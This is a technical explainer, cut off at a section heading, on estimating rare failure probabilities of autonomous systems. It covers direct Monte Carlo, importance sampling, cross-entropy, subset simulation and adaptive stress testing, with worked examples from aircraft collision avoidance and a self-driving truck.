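# Importance sampling and adaptive stress testing for estimating rare failures of autonomous systems, from aircraft and cars to weapons

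## Why can ordinary testing not measure very rare failures?

Ordinary testing means running a system many times and counting the failures. When failures are rare enough, the count is zero or close to it, and a tester can conclude very little from it. Importance sampling and adaptive stress testing (AST) address this problem using computer simulation. In importance sampling, the tester simulates dangerous situations much more often than they occur in real life, then corrects for this statistically to estimate the true chance of failure. AST uses reinforcement learning (machine learning by trial and reward) to search for the most likely way a system can fail. Engineers use both methods on machines whose software decides or advises faster than a person could, such as collision avoidance equipment on airliners and self-driving cars and trucks. In principle, the same methods apply to weapons.

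### Two aircraft on converging paths

A collision avoidance system tracks nearby traffic and, in the last minute or so before a possible collision, advises the pilot to climb or descend. When two aircraft are about to cross paths and one carries this system, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) calls that aircraft the ownship and the other the intruder.

The system under test is the avoidance software, whose failures the tester wants to study. The simulator moves both aircraft forward in small time steps, feeds the software the sensor readings it would receive in flight, and carries out whatever manoeuvre the software advises. A disturbance is any uncertain input from the environment, such as an error in the intruder's measured altitude, a gust of wind, a late response by the pilot, or an unexpected turn by the intruder. A scenario is one complete sequence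 of disturbances from a given starting position.

The base distribution, written p, is the probability distribution of scenarios in real use. For aircraft, engineers build it from data. Before they developed ACAS X, the successor to the TCAS equipment that large airliners have carried since the 1990s, they took nine months of radar tracks from much of the continental United States, picked out the occasions on which two aircraft came near each other, and fitted a statistical model, called an encounter model, to them. A computer can draw any number of new encounters from this model, first sampling a starting arrangement of the two aircraft and then, moment by moment, how each one changes its motion. The model has to preserve the links between variables, such as the tendency of aircraft at higher altitudes to fly faster, or it will produce unrealistic traffic.

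The tester also has to define failure. In this field it is usually a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet of each other vertically and 500 feet horizontally at the same moment. The definition is deliberately wide, and Katz and colleagues estimate the chance that such an event is an actual collision at below one in ten. The failure probability is the chance of a near mid-air collision per encounter, with encounters drawn from the base distribution. This is different from a rate per flight hour.

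Engineers cannot measure the collision rate of airliners from real flights in a reasonable time, because collisions are too rare. Jet airliners now collide in mid-air about once in every 650 million flight hours, by Katz and colleagues' figures, and the world's jets fly a little over 75 million hours a year, which works out at one collision every eight or nine years. Collecting enough collisions to compute a rate would take decades, and the aircraft, software and traffic would all change in the meantime. Flight tests cannot supply the rate either. The team behind ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for airliners, flew 279 scripted encounters in its two major developmental tests, all in geometries that kept the aircraft safely apart. Those flights helped the team check its simulator and find practical faults, but the team did not intend them to show that the system met its safety requirements.

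That leaves simulation, where methods differ in how much the tester must know about the software. Formal verification can prove, under stated assumptions, that no failure exists, but it needs a mathematical model of the system and scales badly. Engineers can verify a small neural network by analysing its weights, but a network with millions of parameters is generally too large for that. In black-box testing, the tester instead feeds in scenarios and observes the system's behaviour, without needing to know how it works inside. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, judge this to be often the only feasible option for large, complex systems. A Stanford AI Lab post about the survey also mentions a commercial advantage, that a manufacturer can have its product tested without revealing how it works.

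### What counting costs

Direct Monte Carlo simulation is the simplest form of black-box testing. The tester draws n scenarios at random from the base distribution p, runs each one, counts the failures and divides by n to estimate the true failure probability P. If 3 encounters in 10,000 end in a near mid-air collision, the estimate of P is 0.0003.

This estimate is unbiased, which means that if many teams each repeated the experiment with fresh random draws, the average of their estimates would approach P as the number of teams grew. Any single team may still be far off. Suppose that P is one in a million and that each team runs a million encounters. About 37% of the teams will see no failures and estimate the probability as zero. Another 37% will see exactly one failure and get the right answer by chance. The other 26% will see two or more failures, and their estimates will be at least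 twice the true value.

A tester therefore needs a measure of spread, and for rare events the useful one is the relative error, the standard error of the estimate divided by the quantity estimated. Biondini (2015), in *An Introduction to Rare Event Simulation and Importance Sampling*, derives it in a few lines. Score each run 1 if the system fails and 0 if it does not. The average score is P. Since 1 squared is 1 and 0 squared is 0, the average of the squared scores is also P, and so the variance of one score (the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean) is P − P². Averaging n independent runs divides this variance by n. The standard error is the square root of the result, √(P(1 − P)/n), and dividing by P gives:

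relative error = √((1 − P)/(nP))

When P is tiny, 1 − P is almost 1, so the relative error is about 1/√(nP), where nP is the expected number of failures in n runs. More runs therefore improve precision only by producing more failures. A relative error of 10% takes about a hundred failures, whatever the system. If failures come once in a million runs, that means about 100 million runs, which is also Biondini's figure. For a probability of one in a billion, the same precision takes 100 billion runs. Katz and colleagues write that a probability of that size calls for billions of simulated encounters. That is on the low side, because the tester expects only one failure in one billion runs, which gives a relative error of 100%.

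The formula does not depend on how complex the scenarios are, so a scenario with two thousand separate disturbances needs no more runs than one with two. Direct Monte Carlo is hard to improve on when failures are common.

Whether direct testing is practical depends on how long each run takes. Aircraft can be simulated as moving points because the definition of a near mid-air collision ignores their shape, but a complete driving system takes more computation. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial self-driving truck's path-planning software as a black box. In their main scenario, another vehicle cuts into the truck's lane while simulated sensor noise shifts the position at which the truck perceives it. They ran this scenario 2,000 times by direct Monte Carlo, which took a little over 26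 hours, or about 47 seconds per run. At that rate, 100 million runs would take one machine about 150 years.

Many machines could share the work, which would cost about $1.6 million at the cloud price of $1.20 an hour that Warner and colleagues quote. A large company could pay that for one scenario, but it would have to pay again for every other scenario and after every change to the software. Developers change the software constantly. The ACAS X team, for example, spent 15 months alternating between evaluation and adjustment. Measuring a failure rate of one in a billion would cost a thousand times as much.

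### When the count is zero

The truck's 2,000 runs produced no collisions. In the same comparison, a simple driver model that researchers often use in place of a real planner collided in 40% of its runs, so the commercial planner is clearly much better. But the runs don't show how good it is, because they give an estimated collision rate of zero, and nobody believes that the truck can never crash.

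Surgeons face the same problem when an operation has had no complications so far. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) pointed out in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that after n patients without a complication, the risk could still be as high as 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If each run fails independently with probability P, the chance that n runs all pass is (1 − P)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives P ≈ 3/n when P is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996. Any larger P would make a clean record even less likely, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that P is below 3/n.

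For the truck, the upper bound is 3/2,000, or 0.15%, so 2,000 runs without a collision are compatible with a collision in about every 700 cut-ins under the simulated noise. To claim a failure probability below one in a million, a tester needs about 3 million runs without a failure, which take four and a half years of machine time at 47 seconds each. This is far fewer than the 100 million runs above because it gives only an upper bound, and the true value may lie anywhere below it.

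The truck's planner could fail. Warner and colleagues also tried two methods that deliberately search for dangerous situations, including adaptive stress testing (AST). After 1,000 training runs each, both methods produced collisions within 300 further runs of the cut-in scenario.

The rule of three holds only for independent draws from the base distribution. If all 279 scripted ACAS Xa encounters had passed without incident, 3/279 would still not be a valid upper bound on the failure rate, because the test team chose those encounters for their safety margins. A search for failures that finds none does not justify a 3/n bound either. The Stanford AI Lab lists how confident anyone can be in a system's safety after such a search as one of the field's unsolved problems.

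### Three tasks that share a simulator

In the 300 runs after training, AST made the truck collide 94.6% of the time. This is the success rate of the search, which had learned to choose noise that causes collisions, not the failure rate of the truck. The two are easy to confuse because testers use the same simulator, and often the same vocabulary, for three different jobs, which Corso and colleagues distinguish.

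Falsification means finding any scenario in which the system breaks its safety requirement, however unlikely that scenario is. A failure in an encounter where the altimeter reads thousands of feet wrong for a full minute is a valid result, although it may be too unlikely to be worth an engineer's time.

Most-likely failure analysis also uses the base distribution, p. Among all the scenarios that end in failure, the tester looks for the one with the highest likelihood under p. Adaptive stress testing (AST) is a method of this kind.

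Failure probability estimation measures how often a system will fail. The tester has to add up the likelihood of every failing scenario, including the many dull ones that nobody would pick as examples. Importance sampling does this with fewer runs than direct Monte Carlo, which relies on brute force. Corso and colleagues link this task to acceptance and certification, where an authority has to decide whether a system is safe enough to use.

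A system's most likely failure can be a poor guide to how often it fails. Suppose that one avoidance system fails in a single scenario, which has a probability of one in 100 million, and another fails in 100,000 different scenarios, each with a probability of one in 10 billion. The first system's most likely failure is 100 times more probable than the second's, but the second system's total failure probability is one in 100,000, which is 1,000 times higher than the first's. A regulator who wanted the failure rate but was given only the most likely failure would approve the wrong system.

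Corso and colleagues call the algorithm that picks the disturbances an "adversary". The term "search agent" is less likely to mislead, because the algorithm is a testing tool that the tester switches on and off. A real opponent is a person, force or machine that chooses its actions to make the system fail.

The failure probability P has no value until somebody supplies the base distribution. For airliners, that distribution came from radar tracks of pilots who were presumably all trying to avoid collisions. Warner and colleagues based theirs on a requirement rather than measurements. They used a bell curve of position errors that widens with distance, and treated it as an upper bound on the noise of any sensor that meets the specification. A different curve would give the same truck a different P. A weapon faces an opponent, and neither radar records nor a sensor specification can establish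 how often that opponent will choose one tactic over another. So anyone given a failure probability, however precise, has to ask which scenarios it assumes and who chose them.

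## How does importance sampling get a true probability from a biased sample?

Importance sampling takes the base distribution p as given and changes only which scenarios the simulator runs. The tester chooses a second distribution, the proposal distribution q, under which dangerous scenarios are common, and the simulator draws its scenarios from q. The tester then weights each failure by p divided by q for that scenario, which is also called the likelihood ratio. The average of these weights over all runs, with non-failures counted as zero, estimates the failure probability under p.

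### Loaded dice

An example from *Monte Carlo* (Kahn, 1957) shows why this works. It estimates the chance of throwing a total of three with two dice. Herman Kahn, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, wrote the report with Irwin Mann. The true chance is 1 in 18, because two of the 36 combinations (one-two and two-one) make three. Someone who didn't know this could throw the dice many times and count how often they total three. By the formula for direct simulation, a relative error of 10% would take 1,700 throws.

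If the thrower loads both dice so that one and two each come up a third of the time instead of a sixth, each winning combination becomes four times as likely, and a total of three comes up in two throws out of nine. The count is now four times too high on average, so the thrower multiplies it by 1/4. Reaching the same 10% error takes 350 throws. With dice that show only ones and twos, half of all throws total three, the weight falls to 1/9, and 100 throws are enough.

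Kahn stresses that the weight is easy to compute even when the answer is not. The thrower knows how the dice are loaded, and the 1/4 follows from that alone. In testing, the weight depends only on p and q, so the system under test can be a black box. The environment can't be one, because the tester needs a formula for how likely each scenario is under p. A simulator that produces realistic traffic is not enough if the tester can't calculate how probable each piece of that traffic was.

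### The estimator, step by step

Write x for a scenario and p(x) for its probability density (its likelihood per unit of range, for quantities that vary continuously). Let f(x) be 1 if the system fails in scenario x and 0 if it doesn't. The failure probability is then

P = ∫ f(x) p(x) dx

Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the value of this integral unchanged:

P = ∫ f(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · q(x) dx

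The expression is now an average over scenarios drawn from q. What it averages is f(x)w(x), where w(x) = p(x)/q(x) is the weight. The tester can therefore draw n scenarios x₁, …, xₙ from q, run each one, score it 0 if the system passes and w(x) if it fails, and take the mean:

estimate = (1/n) · [f(x₁)w(x₁) + … + f(xₙ)w(xₙ)]

This estimate is unbiased because the expected score of a single run is ∫ f(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · q(x) dx. The two q's cancel, leaving ∫ f(x)p(x) dx, which is P. The mean of n such scores therefore also has expected value P, for any n.

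The cancellation requires q to be positive wherever a failure has positive probability under p, but q can safely be zero where no failures occur. If q is zero over some of the failures, the simulator never draws them, and the estimate converges to P minus their probability, an error that extra runs don't correct.

Lam (2021), in *Variance Reduction and Rare-Event Simulation*, sets an exercise on this condition. The goal is to estimate the chance that a standard normal variable (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) exceeds 10. The candidates for q are a normal curve centred at 20, a uniform distribution from −20 to 20, and an exponential distribution, which produces only positive numbers. The normal curve meets the condition, and so does the exponential, because the negative numbers it omits are not failures. The uniform distribution violates it by omitting values above 20, but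 those values are so improbable under the standard normal that the error is negligible.

Testers of a real system don't know in advance where its failures are, so the safe course is to keep q positive wherever p is. Even then, some failures may be so rare under q that a finite set of runs misses them.

### Spread, and the best possible proposal

Every q that meets the condition gives an unbiased estimate, but some give far more scattered estimates than others. The variance of one score is the mean of its square minus P². Since f is only ever 0 or 1, the mean square, or second moment, is

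M = ∫ f(x) w(x)² q(x) dx = ∫ f(x) w(x) p(x) dx

and the relative error after n runs is √((M/P² − 1)/n). Setting q equal to p makes every weight 1 and M equal to P, which brings back the formula for direct simulation. Importance sampling does better whenever M is smaller than P, and the second form of the integral gives the condition for that: among failures as they occur in real use, the average weight must be below 1. A proposal that makes some likely failures rarer than they really are gives them weights above 1, and can need far more runs than direct simulation. Lam calls the method a "double-edged sword" for this reason.

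A variance can't be negative, so M can never fall below P². It reaches P² only if every run has the same score, and one proposal achieves that:

q*(x) = f(x) p(x) / P

The ideal sampling distribution is p restricted to the failures and divided by the failure probability P so that it totals 1. This is the distribution of scenarios given that the system fails. Every run drawn from it ends in failure and has weight p(x) / (p(x)/P) = P, so a single run gives the exact answer.

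Kahn's dice example can also reach this limit. If the first die is loaded to show only one or two, with equal chances, and the second is loaded to show whichever number brings the total to three, every throw succeeds and has a weight of exactly 1/18.

Nobody can use the ideal proposal, because its formula contains P, the number that the tester is trying to find. It also contains f, so the tester would have to know which scenarios fail before running any of them. The failures found by direct simulation are draws from q*, but each takes 1/P runs on average to find, and the tester still can't weight it without knowing P. Kahn remarks that working out the perfect bias takes the same computation as solving the original problem, and sometimes more.

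The ideal q is still a useful guide. The lecture notes *Importance sampling II* recommend a q that is large where failures happen and p is large, so that the weights on failures are nearly constant. If there is no better idea, they suggest choosing q from the same family of distributions as p and changing the parameters.

### One disturbance, worked through

Suppose a system fails whenever a single disturbance Z, say a sensor error measured in standard deviations, exceeds 4. Under p, Z is standard normal. Tables of the normal distribution give P = 3.17 in 100,000, a known answer for checking the estimate. Direct simulation needs about 3.2 million runs for a relative error of 10%.

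For q, take the same bell curve centred at 4. Half of its draws are failures. The density of p at x is exp(−x²/2)/√(2π), that of q is exp(−(x−4)²/2)/√(2π), and the constants cancel in the ratio:

w(x) = exp(−x²/2 + (x−4)²/2) = exp(8 − 4x)

Four draws from q might come out like this:

| Draw x | Does the system fail? | Weight exp(8 − 4x) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | no | 0.00823 | 0 |
| 4.1 | yes | 0.000225 | 0.000225 |
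| 4.7 | yes | 0.0000204 | 0.0000204 |
| 5.6 | yes | 0.00000056 | 0.00000056 |

The mean score is 0.0000615, about twice the true value of 0.0000317. This is a poor estimate, but four direct runs would almost certainly have given an estimate of zero. The weights fall quickly as x rises because q raises the probability of large disturbances by a larger factor than that of moderate ones.

To find how many runs are enough, put the weight into the second moment. The integrand w(x)p(x) is exp(8 − 4x − x²/2)/√(2π). Completing the square turns the exponent into 16 − (x+4)²/2, which is a normal curve centred at −4 and multiplied by exp(16). The area of that curve above 4 is the same as the area of a standard normal above 8, so

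M = exp(16) · P(Z > 8) ≈ 8.89 million × 6.22 × 10⁻¹⁶ ≈ 5.53 × 10⁻⁹

P² is 1.003 × 10⁻⁹, so M/P² is about 5.51. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 0.1² gives about 450 runs. Moving one curve reduces the number of runs by a factor of 7,000.

Importance sampling saves more runs as the event becomes rarer. Lam shows that for this kind of shift the number of runs needed grows only polynomially with the threshold, while for direct simulation it grows exponentially with the threshold's square. If failure means a disturbance above 10, direct simulation needs about 10²⁵ runs for 10% relative error, which would take about 400 million years at a billion runs per second. Sampling from a normal curve centred at 10 needs about 1,200 runs.

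The shifted normal still wastes half its runs, which land on the safe side and score zero. *Importance sampling II* suggests a distribution that starts at 4 and falls away exponentially. If its density falls at a rate of 4 per unit, about as steeply as the bell curve does there, no score exceeds 0.0000335 and about nine runs in ten score within 10% of the true answer. The relative error of a single run is then about 10%. But this works only because the example specifies exactly where failure begins, which no black-box test does.

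A proposal also works well only for the question it was designed for. Suppose the tester reuses draws from the normal curve centred at 4 to estimate how often Z is negative, which is half the time. Direct simulation needs 100 runs for 10% relative error. The shifted curve hardly ever produces a negative number, and when it does the weight is very large, so the same formula gives about 3.6 billion runs. Kahn warned of this problem in his study of a radiation shield, where a design that was accurate for the particles that got through was very poor for those that bounced back. A simulation tilted toward collisions is likely to be just as poor for estimating how often an avoidance system raises needless alerts.

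### Sequences of disturbances

If the disturbances in a scenario are independent, the probability of the sequence is the product of their probabilities, so its weight is the product of their weights. Biondini illustrates this with a random walk of 100 steps, each equally likely to go left or right, which is equivalent to 100 coin tosses. The rare event is equivalent to 85 or more heads, which has a probability of 2.4 × 10⁻¹³. In 100,000 direct runs, no sequence had more than 75 heads.

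Biondini then biases the coin so that heads come up 70% of the time. Each head now has a weight of 0.5/0.7 and each tail 0.5/0.3, so a sequence with exactly 85 heads has a weight of about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰. For a relative error of 10%, direct simulation would need about 400 trillion runs, the 70% coin about 300,000, and a coin that lands heads 85% of the time only about 540.

The 85% coin does so much better because it is close to the ideal proposal. Among sequences that reach 85 heads by luck, more than four in five have exactly 85, so a typical failing sequence looks like one from a coin with an 85% bias. The 70% coin reaches 85 heads only about once in 2,500 runs. So even when two proposals both push in the right direction, one can need several hundred times as many runs as the other. With real systems, a tester usually has to learn the right amount of tilt from the simulations.

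### From radiation shields to false alarms

Physicists developed importance sampling to study radiation shields. A good shield stops nearly every particle, so a simulation that samples particle paths at their true probabilities uses almost all its computation on particles that never get through. In *Particle histories for plane slabs*, Kahn (1948) sought a compromise between simulating many simple particle histories and fewer, more complicated ones.

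Andral (2022), in *An attempt to trace the birth of importance sampling*, finds the identity, in which one density is multiplied and divided by another, in a report Kahn dated 14 June 1949. Gerald Goertzel, who worked on the same shielding problem, wrote a paper on the method a week later. Both called it "quota sampling", a name statisticians already used for something else. Goertzel then suggested "importance sampling", where the importance of a region is the amount it contributes to the answer, and the name appeared in print in 1950. The statistician W. Edwards Deming pointed out at the time that survey researchers had known the method in various forms for many years.

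By 1957 Kahn was recommending importance sampling for problems involving nuclear reactors, waiting lines and war. To study a queue, a simulation can exaggerate traffic or service times so that long waits become common. To estimate how vulnerable an airfield is to missiles, it can draw each missile's aiming error from a narrower distribution than the real one, so that more missiles hit, and then weight the hits to correct for the narrower distribution.

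*Computing Bayes* (2022), a history of Bayesian computation, recounts that John Hammersley and David Handscomb's 1964 textbook, *Monte Carlo Methods*, presented importance sampling as a way to reduce variance. Bayesian statisticians cared more that it lets people compute averages over a distribution they can't draw samples from. Teun Kloek and Herman van Dijk usually get the credit for introducing it to Bayesian statistics, with a 1978 paper on estimating the parameters of economic models. Engineers continued to use it for rare events, and Biondini lists applications in telecommunication networks, reliability analysis, queues and radar false alarms.

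In *Importance Sampling for Estimation of Small Probabilities*, Nuttall (1981), who worked in the surface ship sonar department of the US Naval Underwater Systems Center, applied importance sampling to a signal detector that compares one candidate sample with the average of 32 samples of background noise. The detector announces a signal when the ratio of the two passes a threshold, and a false alarm occurs when noise alone pushes the ratio past it. The problem suits the method well because the only random input is noise with a known distribution, and no opponent is involved. It also has an exact solution, against which Nuttall could check each simulation.

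With the threshold at eight times the average, the false-alarm probability is 0.000792. Nuttall compared direct simulation with three proposals, using 1,000 trials each:

| How the trials were drawn | Trials that raise a false alarm | Standard deviation of the estimate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly from p | 0.08% | 0.00089 | 112% |
| Candidate sample scaled up six times | 27% | 0.000134 | 17% |
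| Candidate sample shifted past the threshold | 100% | 0.0000411 | 5% |
| Noise samples held low enough to cause an alarm | 100% | 0.000544 | 69% |

Shifting the candidate sample made every trial a false alarm and gave a precision that would take about 470,000 direct trials to match. Holding down the noise samples also made every trial a false alarm, but was hardly more precise than direct simulation. Most of its weights were close to zero and a few were close to 1, more than a thousand times the true probability, so the estimate depended on how many of those few turned up. Counting failures would therefore not have shown which proposal was better.

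Nuttall also found that reusing the same random numbers at every threshold can make a wrong result look reliable. It produced a smooth curve of probability against threshold, but with the noise samples held down, the curve was about a hundred times too low at a threshold of 14. Fresh random numbers at each threshold gave a jagged curve, and the size of the jumps was a fair indication of the error. With a real system, there is no exact solution to check a smooth curve against.

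Nuttall concluded that choosing a proposal was "more of an art than a science" and advised trying several guesses and keeping the best. This approach was practical for a detector whose decision depends on just two numbers, the candidate sample and the sum of the noise samples.

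## How do algorithms learn where to sample?

Trying several guesses and keeping the best, as Nuttall did, doesn't work when a scenario contains many disturbances. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) tests software that steers an F-16 fighter away from the ground. Each scenario has six sensor errors at each of 200 time steps, and nobody can guess which combinations of these 1,200 small errors end in a crash. Adaptive methods learn this from simulations. They usually start by running a batch of scenarios drawn from the base distribution, then use the runs that came closest to failure to decide where to sample next.

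### Measuring closeness to failure

When failures are rare, every run in the first batch is likely to pass. If the simulator outputs only pass or fail, that batch gives the algorithm no guidance on where to sample next. Every adaptive method in this section therefore needs a score that measures how close each run came to failure.

For two aircraft, the tester could divide their horizontal distance by 500 feet and their vertical distance by 100 feet, take the larger result at each moment, and use the smallest value over the encounter as the score. A score below 1 is a near mid-air collision. Two aircraft that pass 2,000 feet apart at the same altitude score 4. If one passes 300 feet directly above the other, they score 3, which counts as closer to failure. Another tester could reasonably rank these encounters the other way round. The choice of score doesn't change the failure probability P,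 which depends only on which runs fail, but it affects how quickly an algorithm finds the failures and whether it finds them at all.

### The cross-entropy method

Reuven Rubinstein developed the cross-entropy method to estimate tiny probabilities in systems such as queues and telecommunication networks. The tester picks a family of distributions, for example normal curves with an adjustable mean, and the algorithm searches that family for a good proposal:

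1. Draw a batch of scenarios from the current proposal (in the first round, p itself) and run them.
2. Rank the runs by score and keep the worst fraction, often 10%. The mildest run in this group sets the threshold.
3. Weight each of these runs by p/q, where q is the proposal that produced it, and refit the family to the weighted runs.
4. Repeat with the new proposal. The threshold moves closer to failure each time, and once it would pass the true failure boundary, set it at that boundary and refit once more.
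5. Draw a fresh batch from the final proposal and compute the importance sampling estimate.

The refit in step 3 needs a measure of how far a proposal q is from the ideal proposal q*, which is p restricted to the failures. The method uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D(q*‖q) = ∫ q*(x) ln[q*(x)/q(x)] dx

This divergence is the average of ln(q*/q) over scenarios drawn from q*. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It becomes very large if q gives almost no probability to a region where failures occur, because the logarithm is very large there, whereas sampling some safe scenarios increases it much less. Minimising it therefore favours proposals that cover all the failures.

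The ideal proposal contains P, which nobody knows, but the refit doesn't need it. Gao and Karniadakis (2025), in *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations*, set out the derivation. The logarithm splits into ln q* − ln q, and the first part doesn't depend on q, so minimising D means maximising the average of ln q under q*. Substituting q* = f·p/P, the unknown P only divides the whole expression by a constant, which has no effect on which q is best. That leaves

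maximise ∫ f(x) p(x) ln q(x) dx

The tester can estimate this integral with importance sampling, by drawing scenarios x₁, …, xₙ from the previous proposal and summing f(xᵢ)w(xᵢ) ln q(xᵢ). For a normal curve with a fixed spread, the best mean is the weighted average of the failing scenarios. In early rounds, when there may be no failures, f(x) is 1 for any run past the current threshold.

The last section's example, in which a system fails when a standard normal disturbance Z exceeds 4, shows the method at work. The table gives the values for very large batches, keeping the worst 10% and leaving the spread at 1:

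| Round | Mean of the proposal | Share of runs that fail | Threshold | Mean after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.003% | 1.28 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.2% | 3.04 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 3.32 | 25% | 4 | 4.23 |
| Final estimate | 4.23 | 59% | | |

In round 3 the worst 10% of runs begin at 4.60, which is already past failure, so the algorithm sets the threshold at 4.

The weights matter even while the algorithm is still learning. In round 2, a draw at 3.1 counts about five times as much as a draw at 4, because the ratio of its density under p to its density under the proposal is about five times as high. Without weights, the new mean would be 3.51 instead of 3.32, and the proposal would drift towards the most extreme disturbances instead of the most probable failures. Engineers use the unweighted version for optimisation, where the goal is to find the extreme.

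The final proposal needs about 450 runs for a relative error of 10%, the same as the curve centred at 4 chosen by hand in the last section. Three learning rounds of 1,000 runs each bring the total to about 3,450, compared with 3.2 million for direct simulation. The 450 runs must be new because the runs in round 3 came from a curve centred at 3.32, and weighting them as if they had come from the final curve would bias the estimate.

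The cross-entropy method needs a score and a formula for p, and it treats the system under test as a black box. Moss (2021), in *Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems*, points out that the method also needs enough runs to fit the proposal accurately, and that it can get stuck in a local minimum, where every small change to the proposal worsens the score although a more serious failure lies elsewhere. Moss's variants fit a surrogate, a fast model that predicts the score, to every run so far, including those the ranking would discard. The surrogate then supplies extra points for the refit without more simulation.

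### Multiplying larger probabilities

Subset simulation, which Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced in 2001, writes a tiny probability as a product of larger ones. For the same example,

P(Z > 4) = P(Z > 1.28) × P(Z > 2.33 given Z > 1.28) × P(Z > 3.09 given Z > 2.33) × P(Z > 3.72 given Z > 3.09) × P(Z > 4 given Z > 3.72)

The first four factors are 0.1 each and the last is 0.317, so their product is 3.17 in 100,000. A tester can estimate each factor by counting, since none of these events is rare once the previous one has happened.

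The difficulty is drawing samples that already exceed a threshold. The algorithm starts with scenarios drawn from p, sets the first threshold so that 10% of them exceed it, and discards the rest. It then makes small random changes to each remaining scenario. If a change takes the scenario back below the threshold, the algorithm rejects it. Otherwise it accepts the change with probability p(new)/p(old), or always if the new scenario is more likely. In this Markov chain Monte Carlo method, each sample is a modification of the one before, and in the long run the samples follow p restricted to scenarios past the threshold. The algorithm sets the next threshold from these samples and repeats until the threshold reaches failure.

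A factor of 0.1 estimated from n independent samples adds 9/n to the squared relative error, by the formula for direct simulation. Adding the contributions of all five factors gives about 3,800 samples per level, or 19,000 runs in all, for a relative error of 10%. The true number is higher because samples made by modifying one another are not independent. The cross-entropy method needs several times fewer runs here. But the number of runs needed for subset simulation rises slowly as failures become rarer. A probability of one in a billion takes nine factors of 0.1 and, again assuming independence, about 73,000 runs, against 100 billion for direct simulation.

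Multilevel splitting can apply the same product while a scenario is still unfolding. Suppose the levels are separations of five miles, two miles and one mile between two aircraft. The tester simulates flights with disturbances drawn from p and saves the simulator's state whenever a flight first crosses a level. The tester then starts several new flights from each saved state, with fresh random disturbances, and counts how many reach the next level. This works only if the simulation is still random after the restart, because if all the randomness is in the aircraft's starting positions, every copy flies the same path.

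Splitting needs a score and a simulator that can save and restore its state. Unlike importance sampling, it doesn't need a formula for p, so the environment can be a black box too.

Splitting and subset simulation can also do better when a scenario contains many disturbances, because importance weights multiply across them. Suppose p is a standard normal curve for every disturbance and q is the same curve but 20% wider. For one disturbance, the average squared weight under q is 1.05, which is harmless. For 200 independent disturbances, it is about 18,000, so a few runs with enormous weights dominate the estimate. The Markov chain version avoids these weights because it only compares a scenario with a slightly modified copy of itself.

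Helal and Elvira (2025), in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, measured this effect on a problem with a known answer. The system fails when the sum of d standard normal variables, divided by the square root of d, exceeds 3.5. The probability is 2.33 in 10,000 for any d. One of the methods they tested, SS-IS, keeps the levels of subset simulation but replaces the Markov chain with a single weighted proposal. With 20 variables it overestimated the probability by a factor of about 2.5, and with 80 variables its estimate was about 40 million times too low. Multiplying larger probabilities therefore does not prevent such errors if the samples for each factor come from a poor proposal.

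### Several failure modes

Suppose the system fails when Z is above 4 or below −4, and so has two failure modes. The failing scenarios then average 0. If the cross-entropy method can adjust only the mean of a normal curve, its best fit is centred at 0. That is the base distribution, so importance sampling gives no improvement. If the method can also adjust the spread, it chooses a curve about four times as wide, and reaching a relative error of 10% takes about 1,750 runs. With a mixture of two curves, one for each failure mode, it takes about 450.

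A tester usually doesn't know how many failure modes there are, but the improved cross-entropy method (ICE) requires the tester to fix the number of components in the mixture. ICE replaces the hard cutoff at the threshold with a smooth curve, so that every run contributes to the refit. Gao and Karniadakis built on it to create Safe-ICE, which starts with 20 components and penalises small ones during the refit, removing those that aren't needed. Safe-ICE also draws its first samples from a heavy-tailed distribution, which often produces extreme values, and gradually shifts to a light-tailed one. The heavy tail helps the algorithm find distant failures in fewer rounds.

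Each experiment was repeated 50 times, with 1,000 runs per round. In a two-variable problem with four failure modes, at the setting where failure was rarest, Safe-ICE's average estimate was 1.5% from the true value after about three rounds. ICE with two components was 3.7% off after seven or eight rounds. With four components, the correct number, it was 58% off after nearly twelve. In a problem with three modes, ICE often missed one of them. Its average error was 24%, although its estimates varied by only 7% between repetitions, so consistent estimates were not necessarily accurate. Safe-ICE was 8% off.

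Safe-ICE is less useful for long scenarios, which have many variables. When the number of normal variables d is large, nearly all the probability lies in a thin shell about √d from the centre, and a heavy-tailed distribution wastes most of its samples outside this shell. Gao and Karniadakis therefore reduce the tail as d grows, and their tests use at most 20 variables. The heavy tail protects the search, but it fades out before the final batch and so doesn't protect the final estimate.

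Helal and Elvira designed subset adaptive importance sampling (SAIS) to keep proposals from crowding into one failure mode. SS-IS moves its single proposal to the most probable sample it has found, which can keep the proposal in one mode for the rest of the run. SAIS runs several proposals side by side and uses the best samples from each to set the next threshold, so a proposal near an easy failure doesn't determine the threshold alone. It weights each sample by p divided by the average density of all the proposals, which prevents a very large weight when a sample is unlikely under one proposal but more likely under another. It also reuses samples from earlier rounds, though this improved results only slightly.

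On a problem with four failure modes and a failure probability of 6.4 in 100,000, Helal and Elvira's best results varied between repetitions by 22% for SS-IS, 45% for CE-PMC (a cross-entropy method that also uses several proposals), and less than 5% for SAIS. CE-PMC found only the two most probable modes. SAIS found all four, but only when it had at least four proposals. Its error was 34% with two proposals of 200 samples each and 4.5% with four. The tester therefore still has to guess how many failure modes there might be, and it is safer to guess too high.

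Like the cross-entropy method, Safe-ICE and SAIS need a score and a formula for p. Their test problems are mostly mathematical functions that take almost no time to evaluate and have a smooth, exact score. Driving and flying systems take longer to evaluate and don't have a smooth, exact score.

### Using the slope of the score

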